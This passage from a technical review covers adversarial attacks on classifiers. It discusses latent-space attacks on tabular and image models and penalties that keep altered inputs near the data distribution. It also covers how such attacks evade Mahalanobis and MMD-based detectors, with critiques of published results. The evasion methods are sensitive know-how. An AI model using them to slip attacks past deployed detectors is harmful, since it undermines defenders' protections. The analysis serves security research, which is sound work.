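A covariance matrix can miss a curved relationship between two features. Suppose that $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and that $x_2$ always equals $x_1^2$. Their covariance is zero, so a Mahalanobis penalty treats them as unrelated. From the record $(1,1)$, the penalty is 1 for moving to $(2,1)$, which can't occur, and 5.5 for moving to $(2,4)$, which can.

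A generative model can learn the curve from examples. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code and written $z$, into a complete record or image. A model that learned this curve would turn $z$ into $(z, z^2)$. If an attacker changed the code from 1 to 2 and decoded it, the model would adjust the second feature automatically and output $(2,4)$. Stutz and colleagues used this kind of search on images to study generalisation before He and colleagues adapted it to tables.

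### Encoding, altering and decoding a record

The model in their attack is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a record $x$ into a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean $m_j$ and a variance $s_j^2$ for each coordinate $j$. The decoder $G$ turns a code drawn from that distribution back into a record. Training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \beta\cdot\tfrac12\sum_j\big(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\big)\;+\;\text{classification loss}.$$

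The reconstruction error is the squared error for numbers and the cross-entropy for categories. The middle term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is smallest when every code follows a standard normal distribution. It keeps the encoder from giving each record its own isolated point, so neighbouring codes decode to similar records. The classification loss, which comes from a small extra classifier that takes the codes as input, separates records with different labels.

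To attack a record, He and colleagues take the mean of its distribution as the code $z$, freeze both networks, and search for a change $u$ to the code that minimises

$$\|u\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(Z_y(x')-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i(x'),\,0\Big),\qquad x'=G(z+u).$$

$Z_i$ is the target classifier's raw score for label $i$. The objective is the Carlini–Wagner objective applied to a code. A larger $c$ puts more weight on misclassification relative to staying near the original code, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/c$.

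He and colleagues used $c=1$ throughout, which limits the attack to records on which the classifier is not too confident. Suppose the true label leads by a margin $M$ and the lead shrinks by $s$ for each unit of movement. After moving a distance $r$, the objective is $r^2+c(M-sr)$, which is smallest at $r=cs/2$. The attack therefore reaches the decision boundary only if $M\le cs^2/2$. With $c=1$ and $s=2$, it stops short of the boundary on any record with a lead above 2, even if the decoder could produce an adversarial version of that record.

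In a separate experiment on the Adult census data, raising $c$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the attack success rate from 52% to 67% and the average length of $u$ from 0.45 to 0.85. The main experiment reached only 51.0% on the same data with $c=1$, so some other setting, perhaps the step size, must have differed.

Decoding also alters the record before the attack has done anything. The full perturbation is

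$$x'-x=\big[G(z+u)-G(z)\big]+\big[G(z)-x\big],$$

and the objective penalises only the movement that produces the first bracket. The second is the autoencoder's own error. On a dataset of phishing websites, the decoder returned 95.5% of categorical entries correctly, which still leaves an average of 1.3 wrong entries among the 29 in each record. On the small German credit dataset it returned only 73.9%, so nearly three of each applicant's 11 categories had changed before the attack began.

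### Results on six datasets

Across the six datasets, the classifiers predict income from census data (Adult), malicious websites (Phishing), loan default (German credit), changes in electricity prices (Electricity), handwritten digits from pen movements (PenDigits) and forest types from maps (Covertype). He and colleagues attacked about 500 test records from each dataset except German credit, where they attacked 152.

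The table compares their latent attack with ordinary PGD on a multilayer perceptron, a small standard neural network. The outlier rates and undetected success rates come from the Mahalanobis test described earlier, which measures distance between latent codes.

| Dataset (records; features) | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | PGD: undetected success | Latent: success | Latent: outliers | Latent: undetected success |
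|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (30,162; 12) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing (11,430; 86) | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit (1,000; 19) | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity (45,312; 8) | 62.6% | 0% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| PenDigits (10,992; 16) | 85.4% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (581,012; 54) | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

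The latent attack did best on the Phishing dataset, where it succeeded slightly more often than FGSM or PGD. The test flagged fewer than a fifth of its successful examples there, compared with all of those from FGSM and PGD. On Adult, the latent attack had just over half as many successes as PGD, but twice as many of them went undetected.

The result reverses on the German credit dataset. He et al. attribute this to the autoencoder having too few records to learn from. The choice of $c$ can't be the whole explanation, because PGD on the latent codes, which had no penalty on movement, had a success rate of only 18.1%. An attacker who searches inside a generative model can submit only records that the decoder can produce, and this decoder produced few that changed the classifier's prediction.

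Decoding alone does not keep an attack near the data. When PGD searched the codes on Adult, 79.4% of its successes were outliers, about the same as for PGD on the original features. The search over codes could move each of the 16 coordinates by up to 0.5, for a Euclidean distance of up to 2. He and colleagues' own attack moves less because it penalizes $\|u\|_2^2$. The size of the code also does little to confine the search on these data, since the code has at least as many numbers as the input has features (16 and 12 for Adult, eight and eight for Electricity).

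The latent attack tends to change many features at once, which could make an altered record easier for a person to spot. On Adult, it changed 4.7 of 12 features on average. He and colleagues added an $L_1$ penalty to reduce the number of changed features, but the average fell only to 4.6, while the attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 29.0%. Each coordinate of the code affects several features, so the attacker cannot easily keep any one of them fixed. M-Attack modifies the features directly, so it can limit how many change. The latent attack also does not restrict its changes to fields an applicant could control.

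He and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that distinguishes generated from real data. The GAN was much less accurate on Adult, reproducing 11.6% of the categorical entries correctly, compared with 98.6% for the VAE.

### Does the outlier test hold up?

The undetected success rates are only as reliable as the test used to decide what counts as detected, and that test's printed limit is the miscalibrated one described earlier. For a code with 16 coordinates, the printed limit is 26.3 instead of 5.13.

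The reported figures do not show which limit the experiments used. Clean Gaussian codes with 16 coordinates lie at a distance of about 4, so reaching the printed limit of 26.3 would take a perturbation of Mahalanobis length at least 22. In the separate experiment on Adult, the average change to the code had a Euclidean length below 1. A change of that size could reach the printed limit only along a direction in which clean codes vary by about 0.05 or less. The 16.5% outlier rate is easier to explain with the correct limit.

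But the Electricity results suggest otherwise. The test flagged none of PGD's 313 successes there, whereas the correct limit would flag about 5% of clean Gaussian codes, or roughly 16 of 313. Either the limit was too lenient or the codes were far from Gaussian. *TabAttackBench*, which has the same first author, describes the correct limit, so the latent-attack experiments may have used it too. The paper on the latent attack does not report the outlier rate of clean records, which would help to settle the matter and would also give the test's false positive rate.

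The other doubt raised earlier, about multiplying two rates instead of counting undetected successes, is less serious than it looks because the published rates appear to count undetected successes. The paper defines the outlier rate over all attacked records, but the 16.5% reported for Adult can't be a share of all 500, since that would be 82.5 records. It matches 42 of the 255 successfully attacked records. Removing those 42 leaves 213 undetected successes, which is exactly the reported 42.6% of 500. Several other entries fit the same pattern.

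Using a single Gaussian is a more serious problem. The autoencoder's classification loss pushes records with different labels into separate clusters, but the test measures every record's distance from one overall mean. Suppose two equally large clusters lie at $-3$ and $+3$ along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall variance is 10, so the Mahalanobis distance is zero for a code at 0 and 0.95 for one at the centre of a cluster. Yet clean codes are about 45 times as dense at the cluster's centre as at 0. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may well end up in such a gap, where the test gives it the best possible score.

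The test also measures the code that the attacker chose, $z+u$. A defender sees only the decoded record and would have to encode it again. The new code can differ from $z+u$ because the decoded categories are rounded and the encoder makes errors.

The code also does not describe the whole record. Phishing has 57 numerical features and a 16-number code, so small changes to those features along at least 41 independent directions leave the code almost unchanged. The test cannot detect departures from real data along these directions. The latent attack may be conspicuous there, however, because decoded records are too regular. The Phishing reconstructions miss about 17% of the variance in the numerical features. A defender with a similar autoencoder could look for records that it reproduces suspiciously well.

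### From a distance to a distribution over images

Image researchers had been searching latent codes for several years by then. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) uses a GAN that generates images of a chosen class. The attacker chooses one class and searches for a latent code whose image the classifier assigns to another. A variant gives the attacker more freedom by adding a little noise to the generated image. The attack doesn't start from a clean sample, so its images are not adversarial examples in the sense of altered real inputs.

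The true label of these examples is also uncertain. *AdvDiff* (2023) warns that a GAN's output is sensitive to small changes in the latent code, and that an adversarial code can produce an image with entirely different content. In that case, the classifier's answer may be correct.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, start from a real image $x$ and express the whole attack as a probability distribution:

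$$p_{\text{adv}}(x'\mid x,t)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-c\,f(x',t)\big)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x'\mid x).$$

The loss $f$ is low when the classifier assigns $x'$ the attacker's target label $t$, and the density $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high when $x'$ resembles $x$. Taking the logarithm gives $-c\,f(x',t)+\log p_{\text{dis}}(x'\mid x)$ plus a constant, so maximising it is a penalised attack with penalty $-\log p_{\text{dis}}(x'\mid x)$. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian centred on $x$ with equal variance in every direction, the penalty is proportional to the squared $L_2$ norm of $\delta=x'-x$, up to a constant. If the Gaussian has covariance $\Sigma/(2\lambda)$ instead, the penalty is $\lambda\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ up to a constant, which is $\lambda$ times the squared Mahalanobis length used in the attacks on tabular data.

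Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model fitted to variations of the single image $x$. For handwritten digits they shifted, rotated and warped each image, on the assumption that none of this changes which digit it shows. They then trained an energy-based model on the results. Such a model assigns a number $E(x')$ to every image, with density proportional to $e^{-E(x')}$. The attacker draws samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step up the gradient of $\log p_{\text{adv}}$ and adds random noise:

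$$x'_{k+1}=x'_k+\frac{s}{2}\Big(-c\,\nabla f(x'_k,t)-\nabla E(x'_k)\Big)+\sqrt{s}\;\xi_k .$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is standard normal noise. The attacker doesn't need to know the density's normalizing constant, because its gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues generated 1,800 altered digits and tuned each attack so that people still recognised the original digit in roughly 90% of cases. Against a network trained on PGD examples, PGD succeeded 25.3% of the time and the new attack 100%. The 100% figure overstates the method's strength, because they discarded samples that failed and drew again. The results on networks that the attack had not targeted are more informative. On a network with a certified defence, which carries a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, the new attack succeeded 39.2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for PGD. People recognised the original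 digit in 92.6% of the new attack's images, so the larger changes had mostly preserved the true label.

Energy-based models are hard to scale to detailed photographs, so for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model, fine-tuned on the one photograph under attack. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in $T$ steps. At step $t$, the noisy image relates to the finished one by $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a known constant. The network predicts the noise, and rearranging gives an early estimate of the finished image:

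$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's loss on this estimate and shifts the mean of the next denoising step by $(c/T)\,\Sigma_\theta\, g$, where $g$ is the direction that lowers the loss fastest and $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the step. Each step therefore moves the image a little towards the wrong label and then denoises it as usual, which tends to remove unnatural patterns.

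To test whether people could see the changes, Zhang and colleagues showed judges each photograph beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. Judges who could not tell would be wrong about half the time. The table compares their attack with two others, NCF and cAdv, that change an image's colours.

| Attack on 1,000 photographs | Fooled the targeted network | Fooled other networks, on average | Judges picked the wrong image |
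|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 55.2% | 16.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, $c=5$ | 84.5% | 51.6% | 31.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, $c=10$ | 88.4% | 55.9% | 28.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, $c=20$ | 91.3% | 59.6% | 25.4% |

The generative model clearly helped, but Zhang and colleagues overstate how difficult the alterations are for people to detect. Even at $c=5$, judges identified the altered photograph 69% of the time. The experiments also did not include a density-based detector. The model's density describes the neighbourhood of one photograph, so a high value does not show that the altered image is common among photographs in general.

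Fine-tuning a model for every image is slow, so the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, uses a diffusion model without modifying it. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) outlines the procedure. ACA runs the denoising process backwards to find a latent code that reproduces the original photograph, a step known as DDIM inversion. It then optimises the code to fool the classifier, using an approximation called skip gradients to avoid differentiating through every denoising step. ACA limits how far the code can move but not how much individual pixels can change.

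### What human judges noticed

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people, many more than the earlier studies used. Three altered colours and three used diffusion models, including ACA and the method of Zhang and colleagues. Participants had to pass a colour blindness test and show that they understood the task before rating how modified each image looked.

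Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if its images receive nearly the same average rating as unaltered ones:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta .$$

$R$ is a person's rating and $\Delta$ is a tolerance, set at 0.2. Altered images are compared with real photographs from the same dataset, so they are not penalized for the poor lighting and low resolution common to many ImageNet photographs. None of the six attacks met the standard.

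The images can still be adversarial examples. A dog in odd colours is still a dog, and the definition in *SCOOTER* treats keeping the true label as a separate condition. A higher average rating also doesn't mean that people would notice every altered image. But if people can tell a set of altered images from real ones, the two sets have different distributions, regardless of the density the generative model assigns them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, consistently flagged the results of four of the six attacks, so a defender could automate part of this check.

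### Loosening the tie to the decoder

Two attacks from 2026 still use a generative model, or something like it, but no longer require the final image to be its output. They were designed for smaller perturbations and better transfer between networks, and neither includes a term for evading a density-based detector.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the label a classifier returns. Without a gradient, the attacker must locate the decision boundary by trial and error. Searching a short code instead of every pixel reduces the number of directions to try, but the search often stalls. The images a decoder can produce form a thin surface among all possible images, and that surface may contain no adversarial example close to the original. Decoding also blurs fine texture.

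Khine and colleagues therefore decode both the altered code and the original code, and add only the difference to the clean image:

$$x'=x+G(z+u)-G(z).$$

With $u=0$ this returns the clean image exactly, so the autoencoder's error no longer appears in the result. In the curve example, suppose a real record lies slightly off the curve at $(1,\,1.5)$ and has code 1. Decoding the code 2 gives $(2,4)$, which loses the record's deviation of 0.5, while adding the difference to the record gives $(2,\,4.5)$ and preserves it. Keeping the deviation could also help against a detector that flags records that are too regular.

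The attacker adds random changes to a code near the decision boundary and submits the resulting images. The attacker then flips the sign of each change whose image was not misclassified and averages all the changes to estimate the direction that leads across the boundary.

Khine and colleagues also argue that the differences $G(z')-G(z)$ can fill up to $2k$ dimensions when the code has $k$, which would double the number of dimensions to search. But their theorem gives only an upper limit, and it covers differences between all pairs of codes. An attack on a given image fixes the original code and varies only the altered one, so the attacker searches a shifted copy of the decoder's surface, which has at most $k$ dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from removing the reconstruction error.

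After 5,000 queries, the resulting images were very close to the originals, with a structural similarity above 0.99 (identical images score 1). In targeted attacks on one network, the perturbations were about a sixth as large as those of the best competing methods. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on pictures of faces and of places. This is convenient for the attacker, but it also suggests that the autoencoder captures what images have in common more than what is typical of any one dataset.

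Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, go further and return to an ordinary perturbation budget on pixels. They want attacks on a substitute network to work on other networks. In their account, networks tend to agree near the data manifold and disagree away from it, so an attack that drifts off the manifold ends up exploiting quirks of the substitute. They pass the image through an anchoring operation $P$ before computing the loss:

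$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(\theta,\,P(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Any part of the perturbation that $P$ removes cannot raise the loss, so the attack gains nothing by including it. Ideally, $P$ would find an image within the budget that is close to $x+\delta$ and near the manifold. Practical versions of $P$ include a diffusion model, a denoising network, resizing, and reducing the number of colour levels. Liu and colleagues also learn a starting perturbation that works across slightly different copies of the substitute. They report that ten existing attacks transfer better in tests on 12 target networks.

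Resizing is a very weak substitute for a data manifold because shrinking an image and enlarging it again removes fine-grained noise but leaves a smooth, meaningless blur of colour almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such operations only approximate the anchoring they describe. Improved transfer with a simple filter is evidence that fine-grained noise transfers badly, but it is little evidence of how probable the final images are.

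### Fluency in attacks on text classifiers

For text, a language model can supply the density directly. It gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and the log-probability of a passage is the sum over its words. An attacker who wants a text classifier to mislabel a passage without making it read strangely can add this sum to the objective:

$$\max_{x'}\;L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\sum_i\log p\big(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\big).$$

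Words are discrete, like the categories in a table, so the attacker can either test replacements one at a time or search over probabilities for each word, as M-Attack does for categories.

Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of one word from 2% to 0.002%. The penalty rises by $\lambda\ln 1000$, or about $6.9\lambda$, which discourages misspellings and words that do not fit. But if a detector averages log-probability over a 50-word review, its score changes by only about 0.14, ignoring the effect on later words, so it can easily miss one odd word in a long passage.

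A fluent edit can still change the true label, though. Changing "the service was slow" to "the service was quick" leaves an ordinary sentence but turns a complaint into praise. A language model's probability measures how usual a sentence is, not whether it kept the original meaning, so the attacker needs a separate limit on changes in meaning, such as a list of permitted synonyms.

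## How much attack success the penalty costs

An attacker who penalises distance from the data has less freedom to change the classifier's output. Pang and colleagues hoped to make this reduction large enough that the attack would fail. Carlini and Wagner found it small for most of the detectors they evaded. For a linear classifier, the reduction has an exact formula.

### The trade-off for a linear classifier

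Suppose that the classifier computes a score $w^{\top}x+b$ and that the attacker wants to raise it. With a penalty on the squared Mahalanobis length of the perturbation, the attacker maximises

$$w^{\top}\delta-\lambda\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The gradient is $w-2\lambda\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\delta=\frac{\Sigma w}{2\lambda},\qquad \text{score gain}=\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{2\lambda},\qquad \text{squared length}=\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{4\lambda^{2}} .$$

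Doubling the penalty weight $\lambda$ halves the gain but cuts the squared length to a quarter. Eliminating $\lambda$ shows that the squared length equals the squared gain divided by $w^{\top}\Sigma w$, the variance of the classifier's score on clean data. Raising the score by $r$ standard deviations therefore requires a squared length of at least $r^2$, however many features there are.

In the earlier example of two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, take $w=(1,0)$, so the classifier ignores the second feature. The score then has variance 1, and the smallest perturbation that raises it by 1 is $(1,\,0.9)$, with squared length 1. An attacker who moves only the first feature needs a squared length of 5.26 for the same gain. Moving the second feature as well doesn't change the score, but it keeps the record typical.

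An attack succeeds when the gain exceeds the sample's margin $M$, the amount by which the score must change to cross the decision boundary. This requires

$$\lambda<\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{2M},$$

so every sample has its own cut-off weight. The attack success rate stays near 100% while $\lambda$ is below almost all the cut-offs, and falls once $\lambda$ starts to pass them.

The penalty can reduce attack success very little. Suppose a class has 16 Gaussian features and a linear classifier labels 97.7% of its members correctly, which puts the class's average score two standard deviations from the boundary. The attacker moves each correctly classified sample along $\Sigma w$ until it just crosses. Its squared distance from the class mean is then $2^2$ plus a chi-squared variable with 15 degrees of freedom, because the other 15 independent directions have not changed. A detector that rejects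 squared distances above 26.3 flags 5% of clean samples and about 10% of the moved samples, all of which are misclassified. If the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, the boundary is 3.09 standard deviations away and the detector flags about a third of the moved samples. This calculation ignores the perturbation budget and assumes that the true label survives the change.

### Nonlinear classifiers

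A neural network has no fixed $w$ because its gradient changes with the input, so the formula describes only small steps. If the detector works in feature space, the penalty is also a complicated function of the input. The penalty can even raise the success rate, as Biggio and colleagues found when the classifier's score was too flat for its gradient to guide the attack.

A weighted sum can also miss a good solution. Suppose an attacker can leave the input alone, make a change with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, or make a change with a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5. Crossing the boundary takes a gain of at least 1, and the detector rejects anything with a penalty above 4, so only the middle option works. No weight selects it, because the larger change has the highest weighted sum when $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and leaving the input alone has the highest when $\lambda$ is above 0.6.

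Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe a related failure as perturbation waste. The attack uses its perturbation budget to look far more normal than the detector requires while the classifier is still right, or to fool the classifier by more than it needs to while the detector still catches it. They add that a single weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no value does. A low success rate may therefore reflect a badly chosen weight or a poor search rather than a limit that every attacker faces.

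### Comparing whole batches

The most detailed measurements of the cost come from attacks on tests that compare a batch of inputs with a batch of clean samples. These tests usually rely on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is the largest difference in average value that any function $f$ of limited size can show between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]\,\big|,\qquad X\sim P,\;Y\sim Q .$$

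The functions come from a family defined by a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two inputs are. This choice leads to a formula without a search over $f$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws from the same distributions. The result is the average similarity within each batch minus twice the similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

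MMD also detects inputs that are too typical. If clean values follow a standard normal distribution and $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, two clean values have an average similarity of 0.58. Inputs placed exactly at the mean pass an upper limit on Mahalanobis distance. Their similarity is 1 to each other and averages 0.71 to clean values, so the squared MMD is $0.58+1-1.41$, or about 0.16.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a test of this kind, based on the view that adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution. Carlini and Wagner found that it missed their attack on MNIST when given 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 even when given 10,000. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failure to the kernel, which compared raw pixels and had an untuned bandwidth. Their semantic-aware version,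 SAMMD, also compares activations near the end of the network. It tunes the kernel on half of the suspect inputs and runs the test on the other half. It sets the threshold with a form of resampling that allows for dependence between inputs, since an attacker may make several adversarial examples from one image.

Gao and colleagues also tried to evade SAMMD. An ordinary attack fooled the classifier every time, but one that raised the classifier's loss while lowering SAMMD's test statistic fooled it only 61.34% of the time, and SAMMD still detected the images. They concluded that trying to evade such a test makes adversarial examples less able to mislead the classifier.

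Their third result undermines this conclusion. An attack that lowered the test statistic and ignored the classifier's loss fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time. Adding a reward for classifier errors should not reduce that rate, and with a perfect search it could not lower the classifier's loss. The drop to 61.34% therefore looks like an optimisation failure.

### The measured cost

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, used MMD itself as the penalty. Their attack alters a batch of $m$ images together, and each image $x_j$ has a randomly chosen wrong label $t_j$ as its target. The attack minimises

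$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i\big(X_g,\,X'\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(\theta,\,x_j+\delta_j,\,t_j).$$

$X'$ is the altered batch, and $\mathrm{MMD}_i$ compares activations at layer $i$ of the network's $N$. $X_g$ is a guide set of clean images that the network assigns to the target labels. The attack averages the penalty over three random guide sets to avoid overfitting to any one of them. It alters 250 images at a time with 200 steps of PGD and can change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

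The main experiment used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results against SAMMD at three penalty weights. SAMMD's kernel was tuned on 300 adversarial examples, and SAMMD then tested others 300 at a time, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | Batches detected | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% | 91% |
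| 128 | 58% | 0.3% | 58% |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of batches that SAMMD accepted. This product is a fair estimate because the batches were drawn at random from the same adversarial examples, so accepted and rejected batches should have contained nearly the same share of successes.

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 32 lowered attack success by three percentage points and brought detection down to about the false alarm rate. Raising it to 128 was not worthwhile, because success fell another 39 points when there was almost no detection left to avoid. Kaya and colleagues looked for a weight that kept success above 95%, so the loss at 32 is small partly because of how they chose it. Results at these three weights do not show where between 32 and 128 success starts to fall sharply.

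The penalty reduced attack success more on some networks than on others. The next table gives results for batches of 300 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the highest detection rate among simpler MMD tests that each examined one layer.

| Data set and network | Attack success rate | SAMMD detection | Highest detection at any layer |
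|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 6% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 28% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 2% | 6% |

Attacks on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 had the lowest success rate and the highest detection by SAMMD. On Tiny-ImageNet, the penalty did not visibly reduce attack success. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which makes classifiers more sensitive to small changes.

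Against an adversarially trained network, the penalty still didn't lower the attack's success rate compared with PGD, but it no longer hid the attack completely. With the usual budget, the new attack and PGD both succeeded 42% of the time. SAMMD detected every batch from PGD and 37% of those from the new attack. With a budget of 0.07, the new attack's success rate rose to 82% and detection to 46%.

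The same images, with no further adjustment, also defeated detectors that judge one input at a time. The kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 95% of PGD's adversarial examples, but it had to reject 95% of clean images to catch 95% of these images, which is no better than guessing. Three other detectors had to reject between 88% and 92% of clean images.

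### One layer or all of them

Kaya and colleagues first tried penalising only the last hidden layer, which SAMMD focuses on. The attack's success rate stayed near 100%, and SAMMD detected just 1% of batches of 100. But tests on each earlier layer, up to the 14th of 17, still detected between 80% and 100% of batches.

The same thing happened when the attack targeted other layers. Matching the 5th layer reduced detection there to 3%, but a test on the 14th layer still caught every batch. Matching the 8th layer did reduce detection at the 11th, and vice versa, probably because the two layers process the image at the same scale. Matching all layers at once reduced detection of batches of 100 to between 0% and 3% at each layer. The success rate of this attack was 97%, about three points lower than when the attack matched only one layer.

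Pulling each image towards a single real image did not work as well as penalizing the whole distribution. An older attack copies the activations of a clean image from the target class. When applied to all layers, it succeeded 99% of the time, but tests detected an average of 78% of batches across the layers and every batch at the most sensitive layer. Two images that are close at one layer can be far apart at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked pictures of horses by their distance from a picture of a ship, and the rankings at the 2nd and 14th layers had an average correlation of 0.16. A penalty on the whole distribution lets an adversarial example resemble different real images at different layers.

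### Less knowledge and larger batches

All these figures assume that the attacker has the target network. When the attacker had only a substitute, the success rate fell to between 24% and 46%, depending on the pair of networks. The attacks also became detectable again. When the substitute and the target were two separately trained ResNet-50s, the test at the most sensitive layer detected 84% of batches of 100, compared with 3% when the attacker had the target network.

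The penalty still helped these attackers avoid detection. Kaya and colleagues adjusted PGD's budget until it succeeded about as often as their attack, then compared detection in batches of 50. Detection using the most sensitive layer caught 99% to 100% of PGD's batches but only 19% to 60% of the batches from their attack.

Larger batches restored detection even against an attacker with full access. With 1,000 adversarial examples to tune its kernel and another 1,000 to test, SAMMD detected 78% of batches at a false alarm rate of 4%. The single-layer tests detected at most 27%. The penalty shrank the difference between the distributions but did not remove it, and a larger sample gives a less noisy estimate of a small difference. A company that receives thousands of queries from one attacker could test them in batches this large.

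### The shape of the curve

In other sweeps of a penalty weight, the success rate also stays nearly flat and then collapses. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the very small penalty that hid the images from the Mahalanobis detector had a weight of 0.001. The success rate was still 97% at 0.03, then fell to 77% at 0.05 and 16% at 0.1. The attacker could therefore raise the weight 30-fold with almost no drop in success. That attack tries to keep the classifier's original label, so only the shape of its curve is relevant to ordinary adversarial examples.

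Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found a similar curve with a penalty on the largest change to any pixel. Attack success held steady or rose slightly at moderate penalty weights and collapsed at high ones. This suggests that density penalties are not the only kind that can be applied at moderate weights without reducing attack success. Their penalty does not depend on the data distribution, so the result is not evidence about evading density-based detectors.

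Dai and colleagues' advice on comparing attacks applies more directly. With equal budgets, PGD's images looked cleaner than those of stronger attacks, but PGD succeeded only about 32% of the time. When they reduced the stronger attacks' budgets until those attacks succeeded as often as PGD, the stronger attacks' images looked cleaner. Detection rates should also be compared at equal success rates, since an attack that barely alters its inputs will look well hidden. For example, He and colleagues' latent attack on the German credit data produced no outliers but rarely succeeded.

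Some detectors have held up across a sweep of penalty weights. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether models' outputs for different tasks agree, instead of estimating density. The attacker added a penalty for disagreement to the objective. Detection became harder as the penalty's weight grew, but the AUC was still 0.95 at a weight of 0.995. This could mean that consistent outputs are hard to fake, or that optimizing a weighted sum was a poor way to search for them.

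### Setting the weight

The simplest method is to fix one weight in advance. Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 1 when they tested their batch detector, USAD, against an adaptive attack. The attack maximised the sum of the classifier's losses over the batch minus the weighted test statistic of the detector. The sum grows with the number of images, but the statistic is a single number for the whole batch, so the same weight can restrain the attack much less on a large batch than on a small one. USAD's resistance to this attack would be stronger evidence if the test had covered a range of weights, as in the tests by Kaya and colleagues, who used weights up to 128.

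Even for a linear classifier, a fixed weight can move some samples farther than necessary. If the score has variance 1, a sample with a margin of 2 needs $\lambda$ just below 0.25 and must move a squared length of 4 to cross the boundary. A sample with a margin of 0.1 could cross with $\lambda$ just below 5 and a squared length of 0.01. If the attacker uses 0.25 for both, the second sample moves as far as the first, and its squared length is 400 times what it needed. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work reporting that the best weight in real attacks varies by orders of magnitude between samples and models.

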